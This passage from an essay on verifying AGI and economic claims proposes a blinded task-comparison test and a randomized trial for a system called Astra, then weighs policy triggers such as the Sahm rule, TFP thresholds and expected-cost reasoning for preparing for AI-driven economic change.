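| Threshold | "Most" | Astra's work is better on at least 532 of the 1,000 tasks |
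| Data access | OpenAI chose what to publish | The judge sees every attempt and publishes the tasks afterwards |
| Judge | Readers decide for themselves | Practitioners who don't know who did the work and take no money from OpenAI or its rivals |

The threshold is 532 rather than 501 because a random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A score of 468 or less would refute the claim, and anything in between would leave it undecided.

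Physical tasks count as failures, since Astra can't do them. If they make up 40% of pay, as in the earlier example, Astra would have to win 532 of the remaining 600 tasks, or 89%. OpenAI might object that it didn't build Astra for physical work. It could then limit the claim to computer work, but the narrower wording would show that it was claiming less than the Charter requires.

The test would cost very little compared with the $10 billion a year that would once have depended on its result. At the Remote Labor Index's average of $633 per project, paying people to do 600 computer tasks would cost about $380,000, plus the judges' pay.

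Astra could pass this test without having changed the economy, so claims about its economic effects need a separate test. OpenAI's promise that businesses can put Astra to work "from day one" is convenient to check. A researcher could take 200 accounting firms that want Astra, give it to 100 of them at random now, and give it to the others six months later. After a month, the researcher would compare the hours each group spends per accepted tax return, including time spent on checking. OpenAI would have to state in advance how much time it expects Astra to save.

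### Acting before anyone can be certain

Governments may have to act before anybody runs such tests. In July 2026, the Czech news channel ČT24 reported that more than 200 economists and researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had called for rules and institutions to deal with AI's economic effects. They warned that AI could bring a larger transformation than the industrial revolution in far less time. Korinek, who organised the statement with Brynjolfsson, Agrawal and the economist Tom Cunningham, said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers but may have only a few years to adapt to AI, and that waiting for complete certainty would mean acting too late.

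Some signatories have a stake in the subject. Korinek joined Anthropic's economics team in March, and OpenAI's finance chief and Anthropic's Jack Clark also signed. But Acemoglu signed too, and his estimate of AI's effect on growth is among the lowest, which suggests that people can support preparation without expecting a boom. The statement is about what AI *may* do, so it isn't evidence that a transformation has begun.

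How much certainty a government needs depends on what the policy costs. If preparing costs *C*, and being unprepared for a transition would cost *L*, then preparation that fully prevents the loss is worthwhile when the probability *p* of the transition is high enough:

***p* × *L* > *C***

If a system for paying and retraining displaced workers costs $2 billion to set up and would prevent $40 billion of harm, it is worth having if the probability of that harm is above 5%. But a government would want strong evidence of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario before committing to the transfer they calculated for it, which is 9% of GDP, or about $2.7 trillion a year at today's GDP.

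One way to handle large commitments is to write them into law now and let a measured indicator trigger them. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed this approach for recessions, with automatic payments to households whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. In summer 2024 the rate crossed that line, but the economy kept growing. A committee that waits for more data raises fewer false alarms, but it acts late. The National Bureau of Economic Research, for example, announced in December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007.

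An AI trigger would involve the same trade-off. Suppose a law takes effect when TFP growth reaches 2.7%, three times its long-run US average. If the law used a single year's data, the 2021 rebound would have triggered it. A two-year average would have avoided that mistake, since growth over 2021 and 2022 averaged only 1.4%. But if TFP growth rose to 3% at the start of 2028, the two-year rule couldn't confirm it until 2030.

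Capability tests would give an earlier warning and more false alarms. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition meant to prompt protective action can reasonably accept false positives that a public verdict on AGI can't. A government could therefore use a capability test to trigger a cheap measure, such as collecting better data on AI use, and wait for changes in employment or income before making large payments.

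The indicator should also come from someone with no stake in the result. If a tax on AI companies depended on their own reports of what their systems can do, the companies would have a reason to understate those abilities, just as OpenAI once had a reason to declare AGI early.

Some policies don't depend on verifying AI's effects. A laid-off clerk needs an income whether she lost her job to AI, a recession or offshoring, so unemployment insurance can pay her whatever the cause. The cause matters more when a government decides what she should retrain for, because AI might soon be able to do a new office job too.
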